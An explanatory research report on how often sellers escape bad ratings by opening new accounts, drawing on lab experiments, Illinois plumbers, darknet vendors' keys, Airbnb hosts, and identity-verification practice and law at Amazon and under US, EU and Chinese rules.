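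In the last round, when nobody had a reputation left to protect, 11 of the 34 sellers who received money still passed up this profit and gave the buyer a return of at least 50 percent.

Wibral repeated the comparison with a simpler game and 48 people under each rule. The buyer chooses whether to buy, and the seller chooses whether to ship. Both earn 50 if the buyer buys and the seller ships, and 35 if the buyer doesn't buy. If the buyer pays but the seller doesn't ship, the seller earns 70 and the buyer earns nothing. Buyers saw the seller's past actions instead of other buyers' ratings.

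With permanent records, buyers bought 81 percent of the time and sellers shipped 88 percent of those orders. When sellers could erase their records, the figures fell to 67 and 69 percent. Buyers bought from newcomers 96 percent of the time with permanent records and 52 percent with erasable ones. Buying is better than staying away only if sellers ship at least 70 percent of orders, so with erasable records the average purchase left the buyer slightly worse off.

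### Ratings that can only go up

An earlier experiment in Japan suggests that the design of the ratings affects how often sellers reset. *The Role of Reputation in Open and Closed Groups* (Yamagishi and Matsuda, 2003) describes a market in which each student both sold and bought. Sellers spent between 10 and 100 yen making each item, and the amount spent was the item's quality. They could advertise any quality and set any price. To the buyer, an item was worth one and a half times its true quality. If an item cost 30 yen to make, was advertised as an 80 and sold for 100 yen, the buyer received 45 yen of value and lost 55 yen.

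Average quality was about 30 when sellers were anonymous, and about 71 when they had either a permanent name or a permanent rating. When sellers had both a name and a rating but could change names freely, average quality was 44. These sellers changed names seven times on average in 45 minutes, though 38 percent never did. Sellers who exaggerated quality more also changed names more often, and frequent changers earned more.

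Yamagishi and Matsuda then let buyers give only positive or neutral ratings in some groups, and only negative or neutral ratings in others. Sellers changed names 1.75 times on average in the positive groups and 10.17 times in the negative groups. A new name has the worst possible record when ratings can't be negative, and the best possible record when they can't be positive. Dellarocas proposed that newcomers should start with the worst possible record.

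In the first five minutes, quality was higher with negative ratings (55, against 41), presumably because sellers had not yet started erasing them. By the last five minutes, quality was significantly higher with positive ratings, at 60. The difference between the averages for the whole session, 48 and 39, is not statistically significant.

These results are less reliable than Wibral's. The negative-only version had 12 people in two groups. The comparisons with permanent names are between two separate experiments, and participants in the first experiment played several sessions in one afternoon. The significance tests treat people who traded with each other as independent, which makes chance differences look more meaningful than they are. No one joined late, so every new name that appeared partway through belonged to an existing participant.

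### A small fee

A fresh start was free in both of these markets. Kamei (2015), in *Endogenous Reputation Formation*, tested what happens when players have to pay to avoid leaving a record. Students at the University of Michigan played a two-person prisoner's dilemma within groups of four. Each player earned 25 points if both cooperated and 10 if both cheated. If only one cheated, the cheater earned 30 and the partner 5. After every round there was a 95 percent chance of another, so nobody knew which would be the last.

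Before each round, players could show their identification number or hide it. A player who hid it left no record of that round. Hiding was free in some sessions and cost 2 points in others. Kamei also varied whether only a player's past partners or the whole group could see the record.

| | Only past partners see the record | Whole group sees the record |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation when players cannot hide | 62% | 76% |
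| Cooperation when hiding is free | 30% | 57% |
| Cooperation when hiding costs 2 points | 67% | 73% |
| How often players hid for free | 39.5% | 30.0% |
| How often players paid to hide | 3.3% | 2.9% |

Without any identification numbers, players cooperated 33 percent of the time. Free hiding therefore eliminated the benefit of records when only past partners could see them, and charging a small fee to hide restored it. Players mostly hid to cheat. Those who hid for free in the first version cooperated only about 5 percent of the time.

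The fee alone doesn't explain this. In the journal version, *Endogenous Reputation Formation under the Shadow of the Future* (2017), Kamei puts it at 40 percent of the gain from cheating a cooperative partner, so a player who paid to hide and then cheated such a partner would still end up 3 points ahead in that round. But partners were less likely to cooperate with someone who hid, so players who hid lost more than the fee, just as the break-even condition includes losses from a reset beyond the identity cost.

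Kamei compares the permanent numbers to Friedman and Resnick's once-in-a-lifetime identifiers, which everyone in their model uses. But when hiding was free, Kamei's players hid their permanent numbers in about a third of rounds. In the version where the whole group could see the record, players learned to hide much less over the five games, though the rate stayed above 10 percent.

Hiding was only a partial reset, because players could return to their old record in the next round. Partners could also see that someone had chosen to hide, whereas a seller with a new account may pass for an honest beginner. A fee this small might therefore be less effective against new accounts. There were only two sessions of each version, and the games happened to differ greatly in length. When only past partners could see the record, games averaged 29 rounds with free hiding and 14 with the fee, so some of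 the difference in cooperation could have causes other than the fee.

### Portraits and identity checks

Sellers may also be more trustworthy when they can't freely change other parts of their online identity. Abraham, Greiner and Stephanides (2023), in *On the Internet you can be anyone*, showed buyers a cartoon portrait of the seller. Sellers who had picked a portrait to represent themselves before they knew the rules of the game were more trustworthy than sellers without one. This difference disappeared when sellers could change portraits every round. Buyers' willingness to pay first did not measurably change in either case.

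*The Effect of ID Verification in Online Markets* describes a field experiment with eBay's ID Verify program, in which sellers paid a fee to have a credit information company confirm their identity. The researchers sold items through verified and unverified accounts, some with a good reputation and some with none. Verified accounts drew more bids, but their winning bids were no higher. Because the researchers ran all the accounts themselves, the experiment can't show whether verification makes sellers more honest.

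### From students to sellers

In Wibral's market, the option to reset ratings removed a little over half of their benefit, measured by either the amount sent or buyers' returns. By the same calculation, the loss was about two-thirds in Yamagishi and Matsuda's market. In Kamei's, it was 44 percent when the whole group saw the record and 100 percent when only past partners did. The direction of the effect is consistent enough to believe, but several features of these experiments make its size a poor guide to eBay.

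Knowing which round was last affected behavior less than pure self-interest would predict. Purely selfish sellers would return nothing in round 20, so buyers would send nothing. Sellers would then have no reason to behave well in round 19, and so on back to the first round. Real participants didn't reason this way. Wibral's estimates imply that buyers' returns fell in the last round to about 17 percent with permanent ratings and −23 percent with erasable ones, but the gap was already about 25 percentage points in earlier rounds. Kamei's players had no known last round, and free hiding reduced cooperation there too.

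The effort and lost ratings involved in a reset probably matter more. Wibral's sellers could return at once, without registering again or waiting for the next buyer. They also had little to lose, because they could collect at most 20 ratings in 20 rounds. An eBay seller with thousands of ratings would give up far more. The participants were undergraduates who earned about €12 for an hour and may also have treated cheating as part of the game, though a student sample is unlikely to include any professional fraudsters.

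The computer matched each laboratory buyer with a seller, and the buyer could only decide how much to send. Buyers on eBay can skip a newcomer and buy the same item from someone else, which could make the penalty for being new much harsher. Wibral notes that competition among buyers might instead reduce the penalty by pushing some of them to take a chance on doubtful sellers. Sellers on eBay can also offer a discount to make up for having no record, which the laboratory sellers couldn't do. Wibral's buyers had to leave a rating after every trade, so their ratings recorded bad behavior more reliably than eBay's do, and sellers had more to erase.

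Resetters made up 90 percent of "new players" largely because Wibral admitted only three genuine newcomers per session, compared with about 26 resets. If a real marketplace attracts a steady flow of honest beginners, resetters will make up a smaller share of its new accounts.

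## Cases where researchers could link the old name to the new one

Researchers can recognize a seller under a new name only if something else stayed the same, such as a license or an encryption key. Studies that used such links found that plumbing firms with many complaints change names more often, and that some drug sellers start over completely. The number who do so is much less certain. In the most direct count, between 4 and 44 percent of the new vendors on one darknet market had come from elsewhere and changed both their name and their key.

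### Plumbers with a record of complaints

In *Names and Reputations*, McDevitt (2011) studied residential plumbing firms in Illinois. A firm with a complaint record one standard deviation above the mean was 133.2 percent more likely to change its name. Firms with longer track records were less likely to change names or to exit. Firms that had invested more in the business, for example in advertising, were more likely to change names than to exit. This makes sense if part of that investment, such as a phone number customers already call, survives a name change. The eBay seller histories would have counted a seller who returned under a new name as an exit, just like one who quit.

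The 133 percent is a relative increase, so a firm with such a record is about 2.3 times as likely to change its name as an average firm. If 1 percent of average firms change names in a year, about 2.3 percent of firms with such a record do. If 5 percent of average firms do, the figure is nearly 12 percent. Without the rate for average firms, the result shows that complaints are associated with name changes, but not how common name changes are.

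A companion paper, McDevitt's *“A” Business by Any Other Name* (2011), found 228 Illinois plumbing firms, under 10 percent of the total, that used more than one name at the same time. This is a count at one moment, so it doesn't provide the missing yearly rate. The median firm had no complaints with the Better Business Bureau, which takes complaints from consumers, while the firm at the 99th percentile had seven. A firm one standard deviation above the mean is therefore probably well outside the ordinary range.

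Illinois licenses its plumbers, so researchers can use a license to link two names to one firm. McDevitt reproduces two advertisements, linked by the plumbing license, in which a single firm uses at least four names. Such a link is unlikely to be false. Missed links are a bigger worry because some firms don't register their names. A complaint published by the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, alleges that an Illinois home-repair company did business under several names it had not properly registered, including Brewer Plumbing and Rodding.

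Plumbing firms with several names drew about 4.6 times as many complaints as firms with one, after allowing for staff, advertising, age and service area. Some may have wanted to distance themselves from past failures, but extra names also gave a firm more entries in the Yellow Pages and so more chances to be called. The Yellow Pages listed plumbers alphabetically, and about 39 percent of the firms with several names had at least one that began with an "A" or a number, compared with 10 percent of the others, so many probably wanted a place near the top of the list.

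Computer scientists use the term *Sybil identities* for several identities that one person or firm runs at once and presents as independent. A plumber with four listings comes close to this. The plumber still uses all four names, whereas a reset means giving up the old one, but a count of businesses with multiple names includes both cases.

There is also an innocent explanation for some of the name changes, since a badly run firm is more likely to be sold and the new owner may rename it. But some contractors seem to change names to escape their reviews. The Ohio Attorney General's *Name Changes Cannot Hide Deceit of Two Home-Improvement Contractors* (2022) announced lawsuits against two contractors accused of doing so repeatedly.

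### Drug sellers and their encryption keys

Darknet vendors hide their real names, but they are easier to follow from one account to another than eBay sellers. Buyers have to send the vendor a postal address and don't want anyone else to read it, so the vendor posts a public key, a long string of characters that buyers use to encrypt messages, and keeps the private key needed to read them. Two accounts that post the same public key probably belong to the same vendor.

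Soska and Christin (2015), in *Measuring the Longitudinal Evolution of the Online Anonymous Marketplace Ecosystem*, linked accounts on 16 markets if they had the same key or the same name, ignoring capitalization. They also used the vendor directory of Grams, a darknet search engine. This reduced 29,258 aliases to 9,386 sellers, or about three aliases each.

An alias here means a name on a particular market, so having many aliases doesn't necessarily mean changing identities. A vendor who called herself Sally on three markets had three aliases but had hidden nothing. Markets often closed because police raided them or the operators ran off with the money, so an honest vendor who wanted to stay in business needed several accounts.

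Soska and Christin also found that half of the aliases were gone within 172 days and half of the sellers within 220, so counting accounts would have underestimated the typical seller's career by about seven weeks. About a quarter of sellers stayed active for years under various aliases.

The number of sellers with more than one account on the *same* market is more useful for studying resets. In *Dealing with Uncertainty*, Eschenbaum and Liebert (2021) linked accounts by name and key on Agora and Evolution, the two largest markets of 2014 and 2015. Of 2,344 sellers, about 73 percent had one account, and nearly all the rest had one on each market. Only 26 sellers (1.1 percent) had three or four accounts, and so at least two on the same market. Some of them may have run those accounts at the same time.

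None of the sellers who used only one of the two markets was found to have a second account there. Perhaps none of them started over, since Agora charged $500 for a new account. But a vendor who wanted to escape a bad record would probably not have kept the old key, so the 1.1 percent is a minimum.

### How often the matching goes wrong

Keys can also produce false links, because anyone can copy a public key from a vendor's page. One vendor, gotmilkreplica, posted the key of a much larger vendor, gotmilk, and claimed to be the same seller. In 2017 the Dutch police took over at least a dozen accounts on a market called Dream and put their own key on all of them, which made unrelated vendors look like one person. Missed links are common too. Vendors lose their private keys and make new ones, and on Silk Road only two-thirds to three-quarters of vendors had posted a valid key.

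Tai, Soska and Christin (2019), in *Adversarial Matching of Dark Net Market Vendor Accounts*, tried to link accounts more reliably by using features that are harder to fake. Their program compared every pair among 22,163 accounts that had made at least one sale between 2011 and 2018, using names, product descriptions, prices, sales days and several other features. It learned from 3,653 pairs with a common key how one vendor's accounts usually resemble each other, but it could still reject such a pair if nothing else matched.

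The program attributed the accounts to 15,652 sellers. Of these, 12,155 had one account, 1,909 had two, and two sellers had 11 each. About 22 percent had more than one. The average was 1.4 accounts per seller, less than half of Soska and Christin's figure, although the two studies share much of their data. Part of the difference is probably that the later study left out accounts without a sale.

Two measures describe the errors. *Precision* is the share of the program's links that are correct, and *recall* is the share of real links that it finds. Both were around 80 percent, so about one link in five was wrong and the program missed about one real link in five. The true number of links is roughly

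links found × precision ÷ recall.

With precision and recall both at 80 percent, the false links and the missed ones cancel out, so the total of 12,320 linked pairs could be about right even though many of the individual links are wrong. With the same precision but a recall of only 40 percent, the true number would be about 24,600.

Recall, the share of real links found, is hard to raise because there are about 245 million pairs to compare. A program that wrongly linked just one unrelated pair in 100,000 would produce about 2,450 false links. When Tai and colleagues loosened the settings to find more than about 85 percent of the real links, false links far outnumbered real ones.

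The 80 percent figures come from checking the program against labels based on shared keys, and some of those labels are wrong. In one group of 117 pairs that were labeled as matches but that the program rejected outright, at least 26 involved the accounts the Dutch police had hijacked, and the program was right to reject those.

Vendors who reuse a key are mostly not hiding, which is a more serious problem for the study of resets. The program also relied most on similar names, and a vendor in hiding would change names first. It did find some vendors who had changed both name and key. But it worked best on accounts with more than about $11,600 in sales, so it would work least well on a vendor who cheats a few buyers and moves on.

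Tai and colleagues used court records for a small test on vendors who had more to hide. They collected records on 195 people accused of selling on these markets. In 12 cases the records tied one person to several accounts, and in seven of those the accounts were in the data. The program found none of the seven links at its main setting and one at a looser setting. In three of the other six cases, the raw scores gave at least a hint of a link. In the last three, the vendors had separated their businesses so well, for instance by selling different kinds of goods from each account, that the program found no connection.

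Seven cases is a small sample, and these were harder to link than average because prosecutors seldom list names that differ only slightly. Still, they suggest that recall is far below 80 percent for vendors who try to hide.

Other researchers have tried to link accounts through clues that a vendor may not think to change. *VendorLink*, by Saxena, Rethmeier and colleagues, compared the writing style of advertisements. In a dataset from three markets, it found 15 vendors who had moved between markets and 71 "potential aliases". The cautious term seems right, since vendors may copy each other's wording. Matching product photographs is another option, though Tai and colleagues think a vendor could alter those fairly easily.

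### What sellers do when their market disappears

When a market closes, all its vendors have to start again or give up, so researchers can see which of them want to be recognized. In March 2015 the operators of Evolution shut the site without warning and took an estimated $34 million of their users' money. By Eschenbaum and Liebert's count, about 10 percent of Evolution's sellers moved to Agora, where they had to start without ratings.

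The sellers who moved had mostly been in the top half of the ratings, and many had been in the top quarter. A month later, the largest group of them was in the bottom 15 percent. They kept their old keys, so a careful buyer could look up their past, and a vendor with a poor record had no reason to allow that. The count leaves out anyone who came to Agora with a new name and key, so the true share of movers is probably higher than 10 percent and their average quality is probably lower.

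The move also gives a second measurement of the newcomer penalty. The arrivals' prices fell by up to 9 percent relative to other sellers, close to the 8 percent in the postcard experiment. The effect disappeared after 12 or 13 weeks, about as long as a new seller needs to build a high rating. The average revenue loss was $4,800. The weakest assumption in the earlier estimate of what a reset costs was how long the penalty lasts, so the three-month figure is useful, even though it comes from a very different trade.

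Prices fell gradually and were lowest after seven to nine weeks, although a penalty for having no ratings should be largest at the start. Sellers may have taken a while to notice that they had to charge less. These vendors could still prove who they were, so a vendor who had to hide their past would probably face a larger or longer penalty.

Vendors behaved differently in the summer of 2017, when they were afraid of the police. The FBI took down AlphaBay, then the largest market, in early July. Many of its users fled to a rival, Hansa, which the Dutch police had secretly taken over. The police ran Hansa for 27 days, read messages that users thought were encrypted, then closed the site and announced what they had done.

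Van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018), in *Lost in the Dream?*, looked at all 220 vendors who registered on Dream's forum that July and August. They searched Grams for each vendor's name and key and found an earlier account on AlphaBay or Hansa for 131 of them. The other 89, or 40 percent, had no traceable past. (One sentence in the paper gives 40 percent as the share that came from AlphaBay, but the chart and the count of 131 both point to the vendors without a past.)

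| What the 131 vendors with a known past had changed | Share |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% |
| Key only | 20% |
| Name only | 8% |
| Name and key | 6% |

The last row is the closest this literature comes to an observed reset. It covers about eight people, whom the researchers caught only because they made mistakes, such as registering the new key with an old email address. If those eight were the only ones, 4 percent of Dream's new vendors had changed both name and key. If all 89 vendors with no known past had done the same without making mistakes, the figure would be 44 percent.

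Van Wegberg and Verburgh lean toward the view that many Hansa vendors came to Dream under new names. After Hansa closed, vendors without a past kept arriving, while hardly anyone arrived who was recognizably from Hansa. The timing suggests a link, and vendors whose messages the police had read had strong reason to abandon their old names. But Dream had just become the leading market, and its number of new users a day had risen from about 20 to more than 60, so it would have attracted real beginners as well. The paper doesn't report how many vendors without a past registered in a normal month. A comparison with the previous summer would help a good deal in separating beginners from returning vendors.

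Some of the links may also be false. A vendor who arrives with a well-known name and an unfamiliar key could be the original vendor taking precautions, or an impostor. On Silk Road 2, someone had already posed as the vendor LowLands, and the real LowLands had to warn customers on its other pages. Impostors are probably a small part of the 20 percent who changed only their key, since Grams had flagged just 129 of its 38,416 vendor names as impostors. However, Grams could flag only the impostors it knew about.

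Whatever the true share, bad reviews did not cause these resets. Some vendors gave up good records because the police knew their old names, which made those names dangerous to keep.

### Airbnb hosts who change the label

Sellers can also respond to bad reviews in milder ways than returning under a new account. *Bad reviews push Airbnb hosts to rethink their positioning, study finds* (Stafford, 2025), a University of Manchester news release, describes research on more than 80,000 hosts in major US cities. After negative reviews, hosts were much more likely to move a property to another category, for instance from "loft" to "apartment". The effect was strongest where guests disagree about what the category means, as with "villa", and not where they know what to expect, as with "houseboat". Most hosts who switched chose a category close to the old one.

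This is repositioning, because the host changes the property's description on Airbnb but remains the same host. The purpose is often to avoid disappointing the next guest. A reset would mean taking the listing down and posting the same apartment as a new listing. To detect that, a researcher would have to match the photographs or the location, much as others have matched darknet vendors.

The Airbnb result shows that a bad review can prompt a visible change that isn't an attempt to escape a record. Some of the plumbers' name changes may also have had another purpose. For example, a firm that gets complaints about large jobs might stop taking them and rename itself as a drain-cleaning service.

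### Why none of these is a rate for eBay

The measured shares run from 1 percent to more than 40, mainly because the researchers counted different things.

| What the researchers counted | Share | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers with two accounts on one darknet market | 1.1% | Eschenbaum and Liebert |
| New vendors on Dream who had changed name and key | 4% to 44% | Van Wegberg and Verburgh |
| Plumbing firms using several names at once | Under 10% | McDevitt |
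| Evolution sellers who reopened on Agora | About 10% | Eschenbaum and Liebert |
| Sellers with more than one account on any darknet market | 22% | Tai and colleagues |

None of the rows gives the figure needed to estimate resets on eBay, which is the share of badly rated sellers who leave and then return to the same site under another account. The first row comes closest because it concerns a single market, but it doesn't separate sellers with bad ratings from the rest or show whether the first account had closed before the second one opened. The Dream figures are shares of new arrivals. Even if 44 percent of arrivals were old vendors, we still wouldn't know what share of old vendors came back, because most of AlphaBay's vendors never registered on Dream.

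Darknet vendors and eBay sellers also have different reasons for changing accounts. Darknet vendors lose accounts when markets close, and they fear arrest. eBay has stayed open throughout, and few of its sellers are hiding from the police. These differences would make account changes rarer on eBay, but eBay sellers also don't have to pay $500 for a new account, which would make changes more common.

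eBay's sellers also lack anything like a key. A darknet vendor with a good name can prove ownership of it anywhere, which is why researchers could follow the successful ones from market to market.

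## Whether verified identity keeps bad sellers out

Researchers could follow darknet vendors only when the vendors kept something that identified them, but a marketplace that checks identities can also recognize sellers who want to stay hidden. Amazon now checks every new seller, and it reported blocking 88 percent fewer fraudulent registrations in 2023 than in 2020. However, no published study appears to measure how many sellers such checks keep from returning, and the main US and EU rules on seller identity don't require platforms to look for returning sellers.

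### Checking documents and finding old accounts

Amazon's *Trustworthy Shopping Experience Report* (2026) describes how the company verifies sellers. Applicants must provide government identity documents, business credentials, bank statements and proof of address. Amazon checks these against other databases where it can. It uses software to detect forged documents, and images or video to confirm that the applicant is the person on the ID. After registration, it monitors the account and may verify the seller again if it notices something unusual.

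A genuine passport shows that the applicant exists, but not whether Amazon has banned them before. To find out, Amazon has to compare the application with accounts it has closed, and it says it looks for connections between them. A shared passport number or bank account is strong evidence that two seller accounts are linked. A shared address is weaker evidence, because relatives or neighboring businesses may use it too. Companies are harder to track than people, because an owner can close one company and form another with a new tax number. A platform also needs to know who owns or controls the company.

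Once a platform has linked two accounts, it can refuse the new one or attach the old ratings to it. Amazon describes refusing and removing accounts, but not carrying over ratings. It lowers a seller's Account Health Rating when the seller breaks its policies, and suspends the seller if that rating drops too low. eBay's policy also applies old restrictions to the new account, but not old ratings. A seller with many unhappy customers but no suspension may therefore be able to start again, even on a platform that knows who they are.

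### Which sellers a check deters

An identity check adds something to the identity cost, since the applicant has to find documents and perhaps sit through a video call. Its larger effect is the risk that the platform recognizes a returning seller and closes the new account at once. If *d* is the chance of this, the value of starting again falls from *New* − K to

(1 − *d*) × *New* − K.

Suppose Mara, the invented lens seller, makes a profit of €20 on each of the 100 lenses she expects to sell over the next year. Her good account is worth €2,000 to her. A new account with a €10 discount on the first 20 sales is worth €1,800, and opening it costs €20. Without an identity check, she came out €100 ahead by hiding the scratches on eight lenses for €320 and starting again. Now suppose eBay suspends her for the scratched lenses and may recognize her when she returns. She breaks even when

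320 + (1 − *d*) × 1,800 − 20 = 2,000,

which makes *d* about 6 percent. Even a poor check would keep her honest, because she would be risking most of a year's profit for €320.

If the seller has already cheated and lost her account, however, she will try to return unless eBay is almost certain to catch her, because an attempt costs €20 and might be worth €1,800. An identity check can therefore prevent a good deal of cheating even if banned sellers keep trying to get past it.

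A fraudster with no business to protect is much harder to deter than a seller who has one. Suppose a fraudster makes €320 from each account before the site closes it, and each application costs €20. Applying is profitable if more than one application in 16 succeeds, so the site would have to block nearly 94 percent of applications to remove the profit. If a stricter check raised the cost of applying to €80, blocking 75 percent would be enough. These amounts are invented, but the difference between the two kinds of seller holds whenever the future profits of the one with a business are much larger than the gain from one fraud.

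### Amazon's count of blocked registrations

For several years, Amazon published the number of suspected fraudsters' registrations that it had stopped before the applicant could list a product.

| Year | Registrations blocked |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Over 2.5 million |
| 2020 | 6 million |
| 2021 | 2.5 million |
| 2022 | Over 800,000 |
| 2023 | Over 700,000 |
| 2024 | Not in the annual report |
| 2025 | Not in the annual report |

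The first figure comes from Amazon's announcement of its Counterfeit Crimes Unit, and the next three come from its press release on its 2022 results. The *Brand Protection Report* (2024) gives the figure for 2023. The *Brand Protection Report* (2025) describes the same kinds of checks but omits the count, and the 2026 report omits it too.

Amazon says the count fell because better checks deterred fraudsters from applying. That may be partly right, but 2020 looks like an unusual year. The count more than doubled from 2019 to 2020 and was back at about its 2019 level a year later. It fell 72 percent from 2019 to 2023, but only about an eighth from 2022 to 2023. The 2019 figure may not be quite comparable, because Amazon described it as a number of accounts and the later figures as numbers of attempts.

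The count of blocked attempts would fall if fewer fraudsters applied, but also if more of them got through. Suppose fraudsters make 1,000 attempts a year, and the platform blocks 900 in the first year. By the second year, the fraudsters have learned to apply with other people's genuine documents, and the platform blocks only 300. The published count falls by two-thirds, while the number of successful attempts rises from 100 to 700. Amazon's reports don't estimate how many bad sellers passed the check, so we can't rule this out.

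Amazon's other figures don't show whether verifying identity keeps bad sellers out. Between 2020 and 2024, valid complaints from brands about infringing products fell by around 35 percent, which suggests that fewer counterfeits reached the site. But Amazon attributes the fall to its listing filters, which blocked over 250 percent more attempted listings than before. Some of that increase may have come from sellers who would once have failed at registration but now passed it. The filters may also have become stricter, and Amazon had more products to screen.

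The figures also count attempts, so one applicant can appear many times. If a few organized groups made most of the 6 million attempts in 2020, just one of them stopping could have lowered the total sharply, even if everyone else behaved the same.

The main problem with using this count to study resets is that it mixes banned sellers who are trying to return with first-time fraudsters, who have no record to escape. It probably also includes some honest applicants whom Amazon rejected by mistake. Returning sellers could be most of the 700,000 or a small fraction. Amazon could largely settle this by publishing how many blocked applications matched an account it had already closed.

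### US law checks larger sellers, and only after they start

The INFORM Consumers Act, a US law that took effect in June 2023, requires marketplaces to verify their larger sellers. According to FTC guidance, it covers sellers who, within 12 months, make at least 200 sales of new or unused goods on one platform and earn at least $5,000 from them. Once a seller reaches both thresholds, the platform has ten days to collect bank, tax and contact details and ten more to verify them. If the seller doesn't supply the details within ten days of a warning, the platform must suspend their future sales.

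The platform must also show buyers the name, physical address and contact details of sellers with at least $20,000 in annual revenue. People who sell only from home can keep their street address private.

Congress wrote the law to make stolen, counterfeit and unsafe goods harder to sell, and it does little to stop sellers from returning under new accounts. It doesn't cover Mara, because she sells used lenses. It would also miss a fraudster who takes payment for 25 new cameras, ships none of them and leaves. Hui, Klein and Stahl estimated that about 25 transactions are enough to expose a careless seller, so such a seller could abandon one account after another well before any of them reached the threshold of 200 sales. The platform would have to link the accounts to know that their combined sales had passed it.

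The law may even make it harder to link new applicants to banned sellers. A platform cannot use information it collects solely to comply with the act for any other purpose, unless another law requires it. A marketplace that wants to make these comparisons would therefore be safer collecting sellers' details under its own rules, as Amazon does when it checks everyone at registration.

Enforcement has been light. In September 2025 the discount marketplace Temu agreed to pay $2 million in what the FTC calls the first case under the act, and no second case seems to have followed. The government alleged that Temu had not shown buyers enough information about large sellers and had not consistently given buyers a way to report suspicious activity, but it did not allege failed identity checks (Justice Department, *Temu Agrees to $2M Civil Penalty and Injunction*, 2025).

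### EU and Chinese rules apply earlier

In the EU, Article 30 of the Digital Services Act requires a marketplace to collect information from traders before they can start selling, including contact details, a copy of an identity document, payment account details and a promise to offer only lawful products. The platform must then "make best efforts to assess" whether the information is reliable and complete, according to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. It can use official databases or ask for supporting documents. The trader remains liable for the information's accuracy.

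This avoids the gap that the 200-sale threshold leaves in the United States, at least for businesses. The article doesn't cover private individuals who occasionally sell their belongings. Platforms must also delete a trader's information six months after the trader leaves, unless they have another legal ground for keeping it. After that, a banned seller might be able to return under a new account without being matched to the old one.

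The European Commission has imposed much larger fines than the US authorities, but for other failures. It fined Temu €200 million for inadequately assessing the risk that illegal products would reach buyers (European Commission, *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Two months later, it announced a €550 million fine for AliExpress, the Chinese company Alibaba's marketplace for customers abroad, for failing to assess and reduce similar risks (European Commission, *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). AliExpress has reportedly said it will appeal (Lewis Silkin, *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million*, 2026).

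On seller identity, the European Commission has so far relied on a commitment by AliExpress to verify sellers more thoroughly, with stronger identity checks (*Commission makes AliExpress’ commitments under the Digital Services Act binding*, 2025). AliExpress's binding commitments last five years, an independent trustee receives regular reports on them, and the company could be fined for a breach. According to the European Parliament's *Aliexpress, Temu, Shein in the Spotlight*, the Commission had also asked the fashion marketplace Shein about the traceability of its traders.

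According to the German broadcaster DW, the Commission also found that AliExpress had in some cases failed to penalize traders who sold illegal products, which let them keep selling. Those traders did not need a second account, so a better identity check would not have stopped them.

China's E-commerce Law, in force since 2019, requires platforms to collect and verify the identity, address and contact details of everyone who applies to sell. Most sellers must also register as businesses. Rules from 2021 exempt individuals who sell no more than 100,000 yuan a year (about $14,000) from business registration, though platforms must still check them. The rules also require platforms to recheck sellers' details at least every six months. The 100,000-yuan limit applies to the combined sales of all the shops one person runs, including shops on different platforms. This gives the authorities a reason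 to find out which shops share an owner, and the same information is needed to detect sellers who return under new accounts.

### The missing study

No published study of a marketplace, lending site or freelance platform appears to have measured how identity checks or seller deposits affect re-entry. The eBay experiment with ID Verify comes closest to a causal study of verification on a marketplace, but it measured only how buyers reacted.

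South Korea tried compulsory verification nationwide, though on discussion sites rather than marketplaces. From the mid-2000s it required users of large websites to prove who they were before posting, usually with their resident registration number, and required the websites to store the verification data. It later extended the rule to sites with an average of 100,000 daily users. In 2012 the Constitutional Court struck the system down as disproportionate. Commenting had declined and users had reason to move to foreign sites, but there was no convincing evidence that illegal or malicious posts had fallen substantially.

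The Korean experience is a warning about the drawbacks of verifying identity, but it is weaker evidence about the benefits for a marketplace. A seller who loses an account loses income, while someone who posts insults usually earns nothing from the account and may not mind losing it. A marketplace can also use its checks to keep a banned seller out permanently, which would probably deter more misconduct than making commenters traceable.

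The INFORM Act offers researchers a better opportunity. If some sellers want to avoid verification, an unusual number of accounts should stop selling just before their 200th sale, but only after June 2023. Outsiders could look for this pattern in public ratings, though they would have to estimate sales from incomplete feedback. They would then need the platform's help to check whether accounts with the same bank details or delivery addresses opened soon afterward. The study would cover only sellers who were avoiding the legal check, not those fleeing bad ratings.

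### What checks cost honest sellers

Honest beginners have to pass the same checks as everyone else. The checks may take a company with an accountant an afternoon, but they are a bigger obstacle for someone who has no proof of address in their own name, or who only wants to find out whether anybody will buy their pottery. Only 22 percent of the new Taobao sellers whom Fan and colleagues followed were still selling after a year, so many would have had just a few months of sales to make the checks worthwhile.

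An identity check can also block more honest applicants than banned sellers, because there are more honest applicants. Suppose a million people apply to sell and 1 percent of them are banned sellers trying to return. A check that catches 90 percent of the banned sellers and wrongly rejects 1 percent of everyone else will block 9,000 banned sellers and 9,900 honest applicants. The platform can reduce the number of honest applicants it blocks by hearing appeals, but each appeal takes staff time and gives banned sellers another chance to get in.

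Verifying identity can also put sellers' privacy at risk. A marketplace that stores passports, bank statements and home addresses is an attractive target for thieves, and a seller who uses five marketplaces has to trust all five. Public disclosure adds other risks, such as exposing a seller who is hiding from a violent former partner. The INFORM Act's exception for people who sell from home helps, but the platform still has to show their country and, if applicable, state of residence.

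### Accounts in other people's names

Identity checks have created a trade in accounts that pass them. Amazon reports that fraudsters pay real people to open seller accounts, then sell the accounts. In 2025 it worked with Chinese police to detain 151 brokers who had recruited or deceived people into opening them. The documents are genuine and the face on the video matches the passport, so a check at registration may find nothing wrong. Amazon therefore also looks for suspicious connections and changes in behavior after an account opens, but it doesn't report how often that works.

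For a banned seller, the price of such an account becomes the cost of a new identity. In the earlier illustration with $100 items, an invented price of $300 for a verified account would raise the cost of starting over from about $200 to $500, and the number of buyers the seller must cheat to come out ahead from three to six. That should discourage small frauds but not a large final one. If the account already had some good ratings, the seller would also avoid part of the newcomer penalty.

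Paying to use someone else's identity works much like Friedman and Resnick's entry fee, except that the money goes to brokers. Honest newcomers can avoid paying by using their own documents, which is an advantage over charging everyone. But the person who lent their name may be left with the ban and the complaints, even if a broker tricked them into it.

The trade also makes a verified identity less meaningful. The account still belongs to a checked person, but someone else runs it and receives the earnings. If the platform bans the person on the documents, the person running the account can obtain another name. To keep that person out, the platform has to trace where the money goes or notice that several supposedly separate accounts behave alike.

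### Lasting names that don't reveal the owner

Buyers can hold a seller accountable for selling scratched lenses without knowing her legal name, as long as she has only one pseudonym and cannot easily replace it. Friedman and Resnick's once-in-a-lifetime identifiers are based on this idea.

Most eBay buyers already see a seller's user name, while eBay knows who is behind it. A system of lasting pseudonyms would go further by moving the identity check from the marketplace to an outside issuer. The issuer would check a person once, and that person could then prove a single fact to each platform, such as never having registered there before, without handing over a passport. The platform would have fewer documents to lose in a data breach, and sellers who needed to keep their names private could still build a record.

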